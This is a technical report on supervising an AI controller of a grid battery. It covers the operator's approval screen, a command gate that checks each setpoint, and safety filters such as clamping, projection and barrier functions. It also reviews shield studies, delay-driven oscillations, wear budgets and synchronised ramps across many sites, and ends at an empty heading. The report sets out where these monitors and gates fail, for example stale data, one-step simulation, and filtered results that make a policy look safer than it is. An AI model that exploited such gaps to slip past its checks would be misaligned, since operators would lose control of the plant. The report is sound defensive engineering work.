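Suppose that at 17:55 the operator's screen shows the message "Charge at 60 MW from 18:00. Approve?" The operator can tell that this is a large command but not whether it is right. A better screen would show the proposal beside the plan, which calls for 60 MW of discharge, along with the present grid frequency, the latest price and the charge the battery would have when the command expires. The operator would then easily see that the command contradicts the plan. The supervisor's reason should also appear, but below the measurements, because a fluent explanation may persuade an operator to approve a wrong command.

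The operator also needs information from a source other than the supervisor's own inputs. On the hot afternoon, a screen fed by the same frozen link would also show 25°C, and the operator would reasonably approve. The screen should show when the sensor took each reading and, for important values, a second measurement. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that staff learn to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. At a battery site, that could mean reading the temperature at the container.

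Genie cites sources for its recommendations, and Khuhro presents these citations as the basis of operators' trust. Citations help a reviewer find where the model misread a procedure, but they help less when a measurement is wrong, because the model can accurately cite a faulty reading. For a command that changes power flows, an independent calculation of the result is better evidence than a list of the model's sources.

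Operators also need to know what happens if they refuse a command. In the example, the screen should show that refusal would leave the site on its default of 60 MW discharge for that hour. An operator who fears that refusing will leave the plant without any instruction has a reason to approve a doubtful command. The screen should also show the time left to decide and let the operator ask for a smaller or shorter command, since many proposals will be partly right.

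After a mistake, the owner has to find out whether the operator had a fair chance of catching it. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey result, but a site can cheaply remedy the problem by storing what the operator's screen displayed along with the command, so that investigators see the same values the operator saw.

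The battery site's owner can also measure how reliably its operators reject wrong commands. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners notice them, and a training simulator for the site could similarly insert wrong commands. If operators caught three out of ten, the owner would know that the approval step, as designed, adds little protection, and could change the approval screen or reduce the number of reviews.

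Regular shifts without the AI supervisor also help operators judge its commands. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. An operator who has not planned a discharge by hand for a year may no longer recognise a bad one.

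## How is each command checked before it reaches the equipment?

An operator who approves a plan at 15:00 never looks at most of the next day's 288 commands, so the command gate checks each one against the plan and the pathway's limits. *Assured autonomy* points out that with an external check like this, the model only makes proposals.

### From message to setpoint

Suppose that at 18:00 the AI supervisor requests a 60 MW discharge for 15 minutes. The gate makes six checks, ordered so that each can use the results of the earlier ones.

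Checking begins with the message format, which must include a setpoint, a unit, a direction, a start time, an expiry time and the name of an action pathway. The unit matters because a supervisor that switched from megawatts to kilowatts would send 60,000 instead of 60. A less obvious problem is "not a number", the value that computers produce for an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than another comes out false, so a rule that rejects setpoints above 80 MW would let it through, while a rule that accepts only setpoints between −80 and 80 MW would stop it.

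The gate checks by its own clock that the plant took the measurements less than 30 seconds ago. It also requires each command to have a higher serial number than the last one. Otherwise, a network fault that delivered an old message twice could reinstate a command that the supervisor had since replaced.

The permission check confirms that the pathway is active and that the command's direction matches the operator's plan for the hour. This check would reject the wrong-sign command from the earlier example. The range check then compares the setpoint with the 80 MW limit, or with a lower limit if inverters are out of service.

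The rate check requires at least five minutes between new setpoints and limits each change to 60 MW. The gate should measure the change from the setpoint in force, because the supervisor's last request may not have taken effect in full. For example, if the gate had cut a 60 MW request to 16 MW, a new request for 80 MW would be a change of 64 MW, which is over the limit, even though the supervisor might count it as 20 MW.

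Finally, the gate uses a model of the battery to predict the command's effect. It then passes, alters or rejects the command.

Altering a command makes sense when the supervisor's purpose is clear and the amount is only somewhat too large. If the supervisor requests 600 MW and the limit is 80 MW, the intended value was probably 60 MW. Rejecting the request is safer than cutting it to 80 MW, which would turn an obvious error into a plausible command. The gate should also reject a command that is based on old data or goes in a forbidden direction, since reducing it would not make it right.

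After altering a command, the gate has to repeat the checks, because a change that satisfies one limit may violate another. It also has to report the final setpoint to the supervisor. Otherwise, a supervisor that had requested 60 MW would plan the next hour as if 15 MWh had left the battery.

### Four ways to calculate a safe command

Suppose the battery holds 24 MWh when the request for 60 MW arrives. The battery's own floor is 10% charge, or 20 MWh. The example ignores the pathway's stricter limit of 15%, which would already forbid any discharge, to show how each method treats the battery's floor. It also ignores losses and the site's ramp time. Discharging at 60 MW for 15 minutes would use 15 MWh and leave 9 MWh, which is 11 MWh below the floor.

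#### Clamping

Clamping moves a number that is out of range to the nearest end of the range:

u = min(max(u_req, u_min), u_max)

u_req is the requested power, u_min and u_max are the limits, and u is the power the gate sends. The battery has 4 MWh above its floor, so u_max is 4 MWh divided by a quarter of an hour, or 16 MW. The gate therefore cuts the request from 60 MW to 16 MW.

An engineer can test the clamping rule completely in a few minutes. But clamping treats each number separately, so it can miss a limit on a combination of numbers.

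#### Projection to the nearest safe command

Projection considers all the numbers in a command together and chooses the safe command closest to the request:

u* = the u in S that minimises ‖u − u_req‖²

S is the set of safe commands, and the double bars stand for distance. With a single setpoint the answer is again 16 MW, but the methods differ when a command has several parts.

Suppose the supervisor sets the two halves of the site separately, each up to 50 MW, and their total must not exceed 80 MW. It requests 50 and 40 MW. Clamping each half at 50 MW leaves the total at 90 MW. Clamping each at 40 MW fixes the total, but it would also cut a harmless request for 50 and 20 MW. For a single linear limit, b·u ≤ c, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives the projection as a formula:

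u* = u_req − b × max(0, b·u_req − c) / ‖b‖²

With b = (1, 1) and c = 80, the request is 10 MW too high and ‖b‖² is 2, so each half loses 10/2 = 5 MW, leaving 45 and 35 MW.

This formula always has an answer because it contains only one limit. Every further limit can shrink the set of safe commands, and if no safe command is left, projection has no solution. The nearest command in megawatts may also be a poor choice. If the cells in the first half were already hot, cutting all 10 MW from that half might be better, and engineers would have to build this preference into the definition of distance.

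#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far the plant is from an unsafe condition. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. For the battery's floor, h is the stored energy minus 20 MWh. The barrier rule limits how quickly a command may use up this margin:

h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ) h(k)

Here k is the command's number in the sequence, and γ is a number above 0 and up to 1. With γ = 0.5, a command may use at most half the remaining margin. The battery's margin is 4 MWh, so the command may use 2 MWh, which is 8 MW for 15 minutes. If each command uses its full allowance, the next may use 1 MWh (4 MW) and the one after that 0.5 MWh (2 MW).

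Clamping would allow a discharge of 16 MW and then cut it abruptly to zero. The barrier rule slows the discharge as the battery nears the floor, but leaves some energy unused. With γ = 1, the two rules are the same.

Fast controllers use a continuous version in which h may fall only at a rate proportional to its present value. *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) applies it to an inverter, with h equal to the square of the maximum current minus the square of the actual current. The rule then implies

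h(t) ≥ e^(−ct) h(0),

where c is a positive constant. The right-hand side shrinks but never becomes negative, so in theory a current that starts below the limit stays there.

Applying the rule is easier than finding a suitable h. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as the main challenge: at every point in the safe region, some command within the equipment's limits has to satisfy the rule. The simple function above fails this test once ramping counts. Suppose the site is discharging at 60 MW with 1 MWh left above the floor. The function is still positive, but ramping down to zero at 20 MW per minute takes three minutes and uses 1.5 MWh. A better function subtracts the energy the site needs to stop, much as a driver allows for braking distance:

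h = E − 20 − P²/2400

E is the stored energy in MWh, P is the discharge power in MW, and 2400 is twice the ramp rate in MW per hour. At 60 MW the last term is 1.5 MWh, so the function turns negative when the site should already have started reducing its discharge power.

#### Forward simulation

The gate can also run a model of the plant with the proposed command and compare the predicted result with the limits. For a power grid, the test might be

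max ρ(f(s, a)) ≤ 1,

where s is the present state, a is the action, f is the model that predicts the next state, and ρ is the load on each line as a share of its rating. For the battery, the model predicts 9 MWh after 15 minutes at 60 MW, so the command fails.

Simulation suits actions that cannot be scaled down, such as opening a line. It only shows whether the tested command is acceptable, so the gate has to simulate other commands to find a replacement, perhaps 40, 20 and then 10 MW. The simulation also has to cover the whole period, because a battery that starts at 24 MWh, discharges 8 MWh and then recharges 8 MWh ends at 24 MWh but drops to 16 MWh on the way.

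The result also depends on how much detail the model contains. *TDMOpt* (Tu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to assemble dispatch calculations from ready-made components. A schedule can satisfy a simplified model and still break the physical network's limits, so a separate power-flow calculation with fixed rules determines whether it is accepted. When a schedule fails, the calculation may not show which part of the network model needs changing, so even a correct rejection can give a supervisor little help with its next attempt.

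### Malik's shield on simulated grids

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested forward simulation in Grid2Op, a power-grid simulator. The controller was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learned by trial and error which actions earn rewards. For each action the policy proposed, a shield simulated the grid one step ahead and blocked the action if any line would exceed its limit. Malik describes the safety constraints as "hard invariants" that hold however good or bad the policy is.

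Each episode ended after 200 steps, or earlier if the grid failed. Some tests used a two-level policy, in which the upper level chose broader goals for the grid's layout and the lower level carried them out.

| Test | Controller | Average steps | Average peak line load | Average blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, 30 episodes | Plain policy | 164.3 | 92% | Not given |
| | Plain policy with shield | 187.6 | 89% | Not given |
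| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 96% | Not given |
| Line outage, 20 episodes | Plain policy | 50.35 | 121% | 0 |
| | Plain policy with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid, no retraining | Plain policy | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Shield without the two-level policy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two-level policy alone | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

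In normal operation, the shield lengthened the average episode by about 23 steps, to 187.6. The 30 shielded episodes therefore fell short of the 200-step cap by 372 steps in total. Since one episode can lose at most 200 steps, at least two ended early. When the shield filtered random actions, at least 15 of 30 episodes ended early, so the controller evidently still has to choose good actions even when a shield blocks bad ones.

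Some episodes still ended early despite the hard guarantee. Malik does not count how often each cause ended an episode, but the design leaves several possible causes. The shield checks only one step ahead, so it can pass an action that looks harmless now but leads to an overload later. Malik acknowledges this and suggests simulating several steps. Demand also changes at random, so the next state may differ from the predicted one.

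The shield's replacement action may be its biggest weakness, and Malik describes it differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, the shield limits each line to 100% of its rating and searches for the safe action closest to the proposal. In the appendix, the limit is 98%, and the shield replaces a blocked action with doing nothing. The appendix also restricts the policy to doing nothing or disconnecting a single line. After an outage has overloaded a line, doing nothing leaves the overload in place, and there may be no single disconnection that removes it. The average peak load of 114% in the shielded outage test is consistent with this. The shield can block actions that its model predicts would make matters worse in the next step, but it cannot guarantee that the grid was safe to begin with.

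The two-level policy survived every outage episode, and the shield blocked only one action in every four episodes. The policy was probably responsible for most of this result, but Malik did not run it without the shield in the outage test, so we cannot tell how much the shield added.

In the transfer tests, Malik trained the controllers on a small grid and ran them on others without retraining. On one unseen grid, the proposed controller lasted 190.2 steps on average. On the large grid, all four versions lasted the full 200 steps, and the plain policy's peak load was within one percentage point of the full system's. Malik concludes that reliable control needs both the two-level policy and the shield, but the large-grid results do not show that.

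This is a single-author simulation study, and the paper appears unfinished. In one place it describes the large grid as having 59 lines, and in another as having 118 buses (connection points), but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. It also still contains a note to insert the final figures. The study is more useful for showing how a shield can fail than for its exact numbers.

### Filters on batteries, inverters and grid voltage

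In two recent battery simulations, learned controllers relied heavily on their filters. *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and Hobbs, 2026) used a neural network to run a 10 kWh home battery. Every hour the network chose whether to charge, discharge or idle, and at what power. If the predicted charge was below 10% or above 90%, a projection filter changed the power. The battery stayed within these limits for all 168 hourly steps of the test week, and the filter intervened in 39.3% of them.

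This result follows by induction. If the charge starts within the limits and every filtered command keeps the next charge within them, the charge never leaves them, even if the neural network is badly trained. But the filter changes only the amount of power, not its direction, so it would let a wrong-sign command through as long as the battery had room for the energy. The example site would therefore still need the gate's check against the operator's plan.

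In *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) simulated a 2.5 MW, 10 MWh battery with two safeguards. A mask removed impossible actions from the policy's options before it chose. Projection then corrected any impossible request that still came through. Chen and colleagues switched the safeguards off in turn and ran five trained policies through a period of low price differences, in which each made 6,720 decisions.

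With the mask on, the policies issued no impossible commands, so projection had nothing to correct. With the mask off, each policy issued an average of about 2,259 impossible commands, roughly a third of its decisions, and projection corrected them all. With both the mask and projection off, the battery exceeded its ramp limit about 23 times per policy. The number of commands a filter corrects is therefore a poor measure of how many violations it has prevented.

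Average profit in that period was $18.04 with all safeguards on and $17.28 without the mask, so correcting requests afterwards may be slightly less profitable than ruling them out beforehand. At the example site, the gate could send the supervisor its current limits before each decision. It would still have to check every command, because a learned model can still exceed the limits it receives. Chen and colleagues decline to claim formal safety because they tested only certain limits and scenarios.

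In both studies, the learned controller made impossible or out-of-range requests in more than a third of its decisions when no mask ruled them out beforehand. This may be partly because a policy always trained with a mask gets little training on the limits the mask enforces. An owner who removed or misconfigured the mask would probably see violations soon afterwards.

#### Inverters

Filters inside inverters have much less time to work. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes a filter that changes an inverter's power as grid frequency approaches a limit. The ideal version keeps frequency within bounds in the paper's simplified model, but it needs data from the whole grid, so the paper also presents a local version that uses only the frequency at each inverter and follows the ideal one with a short lag.

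In a detailed simulation of a standard grid with 39 connection points, demand suddenly rose by 525 MW in total. Frequency at several inverters fell past the limit of 0.07 Hz below normal without the filters, but stayed within it when they were used. When the power available to the inverters was then capped, two of them reached the cap, and frequency at one of these fell below the limit. Frequency also broke the limit when the filter's time constant, which sets its lag, rose above about 0.012 seconds.

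A filter this fast belongs inside the inverter, far below an AI supervisor. But the supervisor's setpoint determines how much power is left for the filter, which is another reason to keep 20 MW free.

Evidence from real hardware is scarcer. *Constraint-Aware Grid-Forming Control for Current Limiting* (2025) reports a test of projection on a laboratory converter rated at 1.788 kW, less than a thousandth of the size of one inverter at the example site. The whole control calculation took 12 microseconds, within the converter's 100-microsecond switching period. Calculation time can be an obstacle in other fast systems, so *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual optimisation with a direct formula. A gate that receives a new setpoint every five minutes has time for the slower optimisation.

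#### Voltage

Checking voltage is harder because several devices affect it at once. Suppose two neighbouring batteries would each raise the local voltage by 3%, and the limit is 5%. Each would pass a separate check, but together they would raise the voltage by about 6%. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) therefore evaluates the proposed actions of all devices together. If its classifier classifies the combination as unsafe, a more cautious policy takes over. This protection depends on the classifier being correct, and a classifier is harder for an engineer to inspect than a calculation based on known limits.

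Results from filtered systems can also make a learned policy look safer than it is. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), the system corrects actions when it predicts a voltage violation. The paper notes that its training results include these corrections, so the results alone do not establish that the policy would be safe without them. An owner who sees no violations at a site should count how often the gate intervened before giving the supervisor more authority.

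### What do the guarantees assume?

A mathematical guarantee applies only to the model used in the proof. For the filter on the home battery, Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues state that the proof assumes an exact battery model and that unexpected disturbances would require tighter limits. Their controller also received the true state of charge at every step. They tested it with errors of up to 30% in the solar and demand forecasts, but those errors don't affect the filter's calculation, which depends only on the charge and the power.

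The table shows the highest discharge the gate could allow for 15 minutes at the example site, with an estimated 24 MWh in the battery. Each row changes one assumption in the simple calculation, and each change alters the limit.

| What the gate allows for | Limit from the floor alone | Limit with the barrier rule, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 MW | 8 MW |
| Discharge losses of 8% | 14.7 MW | 7.4 MW |
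| A 0.12 Hz drop in frequency for the full 15 minutes | 13.2 MW | 5.2 MW |
| Data 30 seconds old, with the site ramping down from 60 MW | 9.8 MW | 1.2 MW |
| State of charge two percentage points too high | 0 MW | 0 MW |

The losses are those of the simulated home battery, which was 92% efficient in each direction. A battery with these losses would use 4.35 MWh to deliver 16 MW for 15 minutes and would end below its floor.

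A command can become unsafe after the gate passes it, as the frequency row shows. If the frequency dropped by 0.12 Hz, the plant controller would add 2.8 MW to support the grid, and the gate would not check this increase. Over 15 minutes, the extra power would use another 0.7 MWh, so the gate has to reserve that energy in advance.

Delay matters because the plant's state changes while data and commands are in transit. At 60 MW, the battery loses 0.5 MWh in the 30 seconds the freshness rule allows. Ramping down to the new setpoint then uses about 1 MWh more than an immediate drop in power would.

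An error in the state of charge does the most damage. In a 200 MWh battery, an error of two percentage points is 4 MWh, which is the entire margin. If the true energy is 20 MWh, the clamped command of 16 MW takes the battery down to 16 MWh, and the barrier command of 8 MW takes it to 18 MWh. The barrier rule halves the overshoot but does not prevent it, because it uses the same incorrect state of charge.

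The pathway's lower limit of 15%, or 30 MWh, leaves room for such errors. If the battery holds an estimated 34 MWh, the gate could allow it to discharge at 16 MW for 15 minutes, which would use 4 MWh and bring the estimate down to the limit. If the estimate were 4 MWh too high, the battery would still hold 26 MWh.

A faster filter does not correct for bad measurements either. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese bound how far the grid can stray from its behaviour under the ideal filter. Part of that bound shrinks as the filter gets faster, but the part due to measurement error remains. Errors in the model are sometimes easier to handle, because new measurements can reveal them. *Optimal Voltage Control Using Online Exponential Barrier Method* (2025) presents a method for networks whose models contain large errors. The method adjusts inverter power step by step in response to the observed voltage. It needs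 measurements good enough to learn from, and the evidence for it comes from numerical experiments.

Every guarantee also assumes that a safe command exists. The home battery always has one, because the filter can always choose zero power, which leaves the charge unchanged. A real gate with several rules can end up with no command that satisfies them all. Suppose the example site is discharging at 80 MW when its energy falls to 24 MWh. The rate rule permits a change of at most 60 MW, so the next setpoint must be at least 20 MW. The energy rule permits at most 16 MW, so no setpoint satisfies both rules.

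Engineers should look for such conflicts before the gate goes into service and decide which rule takes priority. Here, the gate could skip the 60 MW rule for commands that move power toward zero, since the plant controller would still ramp down at 20 MW per minute.

### When is it unsafe to reject a command?

Rejecting a command can be worse than accepting it. Suppose the site is discharging at 60 MW with 4 MWh left above its minimum charge, and the supervisor sensibly requests zero. The plant data behind the request are 35 seconds old, so the gate rejects it, as the freshness rule intends. If the old setpoint stays in force, the battery reaches its minimum charge in four minutes. If its charge keeps falling, the BMS protection eventually has to disconnect it, and the grid suddenly loses 60 MW.

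A fixed limit can also block an improvement. Suppose a line carries 120% of its rating and a proposed action would reduce this to 105%. A gate that rejects every action with a predicted load above 100% would block this one, leaving the line at 120%. Malik's shield would do the same under the rule in the appendix.

The barrier rule can handle this case. Let h be 1 minus the line's load as a share of its rating, so h is now −0.2. With γ = 0.5, the rule requires the next value to be at least −0.1, which means a load of at most 110%. The action that brings the load down to 105% passes, and the next one has to reduce it further. A gate that uses forward simulation can get a similar result by simulating both accepting and rejecting the command, then choosing the option with the smaller predicted violation.

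Requests to reduce the battery's power should also have to pass the freshness check. If grid frequency is low, the grid may need the site's 60 MW, and an outdated request for zero would take it away. Instead of exempting these requests, the gate should replace a rejected command with one that it calculates from current data. In the example, it would reduce the discharge to what the remaining energy can sustain and alert the operator.

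The gate should put the operator's default through the same checks. The default for the hour from 18:00 is to discharge at 60 MW, the same as the supervisor's original request, and with 24 MWh in the battery it is no safer. If the gate rejected the request and returned the site to its default, it would send the command it had just refused. Even without the pathway's extra margin, the site can supply at most 16 MW for the next 15 minutes, so the operator has to warn the grid operator that the other 44 MW will not be delivered.

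## Can permitted commands add up to harm?

The command gate checks each command against the plant's limits at that moment. It can still pass a series of commands that together build up a swing in power, wear out the battery or overheat it. A gate at one site also has no information about other sites, where supervisors may be issuing the same command in the same minute.

### Corrections that come too late

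Suppose the example site shares a line with a solar farm, and every five minutes the AI supervisor adjusts the battery to keep the power on that line at a target. Let x(k) be the error at step k, in megawatts, and let the supervisor correct it by a factor g, called the gain. If the supervisor knows the present error, then

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k) = (1 − g)·x(k).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − g, so the error dies out if that factor is between −1 and 1. The gain g must therefore be between 0 and 2. With g = 1.2, the factor is −0.2. The supervisor overshoots, but an error of 10 MW shrinks to −2 MW after one step and 0.4 MW after two.

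Now suppose the line measurement is one interval old when the supervisor uses it:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−1).

Trying a solution of the form x(k) = z^k gives z² − z + g = 0. For gains above 1/4, the two solutions are complex with size √g, so the error swings back and forth and its peaks change by a factor of √g per step. The swing dies out only if g is below 1. For gains between 0 and 1/4, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error fades without swinging. One interval of delay therefore halves the range of stable gains.

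The table shows what happens with g = 1.2 when the solar farm suddenly adds 10 MW to the line.

| Minutes | Error with present data (MW) | Error with data one interval old (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | −2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 15 | −0.1 | −14 |
| 20 | 0 | −11.6 |
| 25 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 0 | 19.1 |
| 35 | 0 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 0 | −10.1 |
| 45 | 0 | −25.5 |

If the battery starts out discharging at 40 MW, in an hour when the operator's plan rules out charging, the gate passes the first fourteen commands because each keeps the battery between 0 and 80 MW and changes its setpoint by less than 60 MW. The gate rejects the fifteenth, 70 minutes after the disturbance, because it would make the battery charge. By then the error has peaked at 33 MW. The freshness rule does not help if it covers only the plant's own data and the line measurement comes from the grid operator. The gate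 should therefore check the age of every measurement used to produce a command.

#### How far apart should the loops be?

Longer delays narrow the range further. With d intervals of delay, the gain must stay below 2cos(πd/(2d+1)), which is about 0.62 for two intervals and 0.35 for four. Because d is measured in intervals, not minutes, a delay that is harmless to a slow supervisor can destabilise a fast one.

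At the example site, a measurement may be 30 seconds old, a change of 60 MW takes three minutes to ramp, and the plant may need ten seconds to settle. That makes 3 minutes 40 seconds in total. A supervisor that acts every five minutes sees the full effect of one command before it sends the next. A supervisor that acts every minute sends three more commands first, so it works with a delay of nearly four intervals. A gain of 0.8 would be stable in the first case but would probably produce a growing swing in the second. (The ramp is gradual, so treating it as pure delay is somewhat pessimistic.)

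A supervisor should therefore wait until the lower loops have finished responding and it has received a measurement of the result before correcting again. If it cannot wait, it has to make smaller corrections. NERC advises keeping the plant controller ten times slower than the inverters' voltage control, which adds a margin to this wait. If the loops settle in ten seconds, a tenfold margin would be 100 seconds, so the five-minute interval is long enough for small corrections. The interval leaves much less margin after a 60 MW change, so a supervisor should follow large changes with a longer pause or a lower gain.

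### Oscillations at real plants

Plant controllers and inverters have produced such swings without any AI above them. *Inverter-Based Resource (IBR), Oscillations, and Grid Reliability*, by Purcell, Wold and colleagues, describes several cases at the American utility Dominion Energy Virginia. In autumn 2023, a solar plant received an instruction to cut its output to zero in full sun. Its plant controller switched an inverter off. Inverters that are off consume a little power, so the plant's net output fell below the target by more than the controller tolerated, and the controller switched the inverter back on. The inverter's minimum output then pushed the plant above the target, and the cycle repeated. Each command was a correct response to the latest measurement. The plant's owner stopped the cycle by adjusting the controller's minimum power.

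Another solar plant began to oscillate in winter 2021, after a switching operation on the grid left it connected at one end only. This weakened the connection, so the same change in reactive power moved the voltage further, which had the same effect as raising the controller's gain. The plant controller overcorrected in one direction and then the other, and the oscillation took seven minutes to die down. Engineers then lowered the gain and repeated the switching to confirm that the plant stayed steady.

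Delay also appears in the field records. *Solar PV and BESS Plant-Level Voltage Control and Interactions* (Fan, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 100 MW wind plant in California whose reactive power swung by up to 65 Mvar about every two minutes. The plant's operator found a meter problem that delayed the measurements. Fan and colleagues also tested a 1 MW battery beside a 430 kW solar plant on real hardware. With moderate gains, a 1% step in grid voltage caused no visible oscillation. When they doubled both gains, the battery and the solar plant swung against each other every two seconds, and the battery also had a second, faster oscillation. Strengthening the grid connection removed both oscillations.

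Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) studied a 75 MW solar plant where voltage swung by 3% in each direction for about 100 seconds after a line went out of service. *Synchrophasor data driven investigation of real world unstable controller dynamics* (2026) traces what appears to be the same kind of event to delays inside the plant controller. Delay can also come from slow meters and from inverters that check for new commands too rarely, according to the preprint *Impact of Power Plant Controller on Voltage Oscillations in RE complex* (2025).

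An AI supervisor can set off oscillations like these even though they all involve voltage or plants' local controls and are much faster than its five-minute commands. *Analysis of 0.1-Hz Var Oscillations in Solar Photovoltaic Power Plants* finds that some plants begin to oscillate with a period of about ten seconds once their exported power passes a certain level, where voltage becomes more sensitive to reactive power. If a battery plant behaved the same way, a setpoint of 80 MW could be within every limit in the pathway and still start an oscillation. Engineers should therefore test the plant controller at the highest permitted power and on the weakest grid connection it may face.

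### Wear, heat and switching

Every charge and discharge uses up a little of a battery's life. A full cycle of the 200 MWh battery takes 200 MWh of charging and 200 MWh of discharging, so the active-power pathway's daily budget of 280 MWh permits 0.7 of a cycle. Suppose the battery's warranty covers 5,000 full cycles. The table, which ignores ramps and losses, shows how long those cycles would last if the supervisor always used its full allowance.

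| Limits in force | Most energy per day | Full cycles per day | Years to 5,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW, charge between 15% and 85% | 1,920 MWh | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| The same, with four reversals a day | 560 MWh | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| The same, with 280 MWh a day | 280 MWh | 0.7 | 19.6 |

Cycle counts are only a rough measure of battery wear. Johnson and colleagues note that the rate of charging and discharging affects battery life, and they recommend including warranty limits in the dispatch calculation. They also warn that repeated operation below 20% charge can cause lithium crystals to grow slowly inside a cell, which may eventually short-circuit it. The pathway permits discharging to 15%. One evening at 16% is unlikely to matter, but a supervisor that discharged the battery to that level every evening could damage the cells over time. A separate budget, such as one hour a day below 20%,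 would prevent that pattern.

An energy budget limits heat less directly. Heating in the cells rises with the square of the current, so the same energy produces more heat at higher power. Suppose the battery turns 4% of its power into heat at 80 MW, or 3.2 MW, and the cooling system can remove 1.5 MW. The remaining 1.7 MW warms the cells. If they weigh 1,250 tonnes, about 0.35 MWh of heat warms them by 1°C. Discharging from 85% to 15% at 80 MW takes 1.75 hours and warms the cells by 8.5°C. Recharging at the same power adds another 8.5°C, taking them from 25 to 42°C before the budget stops further cycling. At 40 MW the heat would be only 0.8 MW, all of which the cooling system could remove.

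The budget also needs to cover a rolling 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight instead, the supervisor can use 280 MWh just before midnight and another 280 MWh just after. In the same example, the cells would then reach 59°C unless the BMS intervened first, and that intervention would be a demand on protection.

Switches wear with each operation. Suppose a site's breaker opens whenever the setpoint is zero, to avoid losses in a transformer, and closes when power is needed again. A supervisor that alternated between 0 and 10 MW every five minutes would close the breaker 144 times a day. The site would discharge only 120 MWh a day and never reverse direction, so both of the pathway's daily budgets would allow it. A breaker built for 10,000 such cycles would reach that number in 69 days. With a budget of four closings a day, it would take almost seven years.

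Some plant controllers also switch capacitor banks, which support voltage. Pudasaini (2026) describes an oscillation alarm that lasted about 40 minutes at a solar plant with such a controller. If a capacitor bank switched on and off once per cycle of a one-minute oscillation for that long, its switch would operate about 80 times.

The gate should subtract measured energy and switching from these budgets, because the plant controller's frequency response also uses the battery. It should also reserve enough of the energy budget for the operator's plan. Otherwise, a supervisor that traded all morning could leave the site unable to deliver 60 MW at 18:00, even though each trade was allowed.

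### Fifty sites making the same move

Suppose fifty sites like the example, with a combined capacity of 5 GW, are connected to the continental European grid. *Market Design for Utility-Scale Energy Storage* (2025), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, gives a total of 16 GW of lithium-ion storage for Europe including the United Kingdom. The fifty sites' capacity equals about a third of that. If all fifty switch from charging at full power to discharging at full power in ten minutes, their combined output changes by 10 GW, or 1 GW a minute.

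The active-power pathway would only partly prevent this. Its 80 MW limit reduces the total movement to 8 GW, and its 60 MW limit on each change splits that movement into three steps. The first step would still move 3 GW in three minutes if the hourly plans allowed it.

Continental Europe keeps a fast frequency containment reserve for the sudden loss of about 3,000 MW. The operators' individual obligations, listed in ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), total 3,157 MW. The reserve typically responds within 30 seconds, and slower reserves then replace it. At 1 GW a minute, the fifty sites' combined change in power would equal the whole fast reserve in just over three minutes if nothing else on the grid changed.

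In practice, when batteries sell power for the next trading period, other power stations normally plan to produce less. The grid has to offset only the difference between the two ramps, which depends on their timing. If the batteries take ten minutes to add 10 GW and the power stations take 15 minutes to remove it, the surplus peaks at 3.3 GW after ten minutes. That is slightly more than the fast reserve, even though the schedules balance once both ramps are finished.

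#### Frequency deviations at schedule changes

Smaller mismatches of this kind already disturb the European grid every day. Electricity demand changes smoothly, but generators change their output in steps at the start of each trading period. ENTSO-E considers 75 mHz the largest acceptable frequency deviation from this cause. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations in the European Power Grid* (Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the last three months of 2024 with the same months of 2025, after the main day-ahead market changed from hourly to quarter-hourly trading on 1 October 2025. The number of hours with a deviation above 75 mHz fell from 458 to 288, and the number with a deviation above 100 mHz fell from 62 to 39.

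Shorter trading periods made each step smaller. The hourly pattern weakened, but the quarter-hourly pattern grew stronger. A large dip remained at 22:00, possibly because wind turbines slow down then to meet night-time noise rules. The comparison covers only one season before and after the reform, and frequency quality varies from year to year for other reasons.

ENTSO-E's *35rd SO ESC Minutes* record frequency dips of about 100 mHz on 2 August 2025 and 117 mHz on 1 December 2025, neither of which ENTSO-E considered critical. Europe's fast reserve responds in proportion to the deviation and is fully active at 200 mHz, so a dip of 117 mHz would activate about 1.8 GW of it. A 3.3 GW mismatch would exceed the whole fast reserve, and slower reserves or changes in demand would have to cover the rest in time.

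A schedule change is most dangerous when it coincides with a fault. In January 2019, a measurement of the flow on four lines between Germany and Austria froze, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019). The automatic control that relied on it left the continent's frequency about 30 mHz low on average. The evening schedule change then pushed the frequency down further, and the grid shed about 1.5 GW of load. A battery supervisor that planned its 18:00 discharge from price forecasts alone could not detect that part of the reserve was already in use.

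#### Why would the sites act together?

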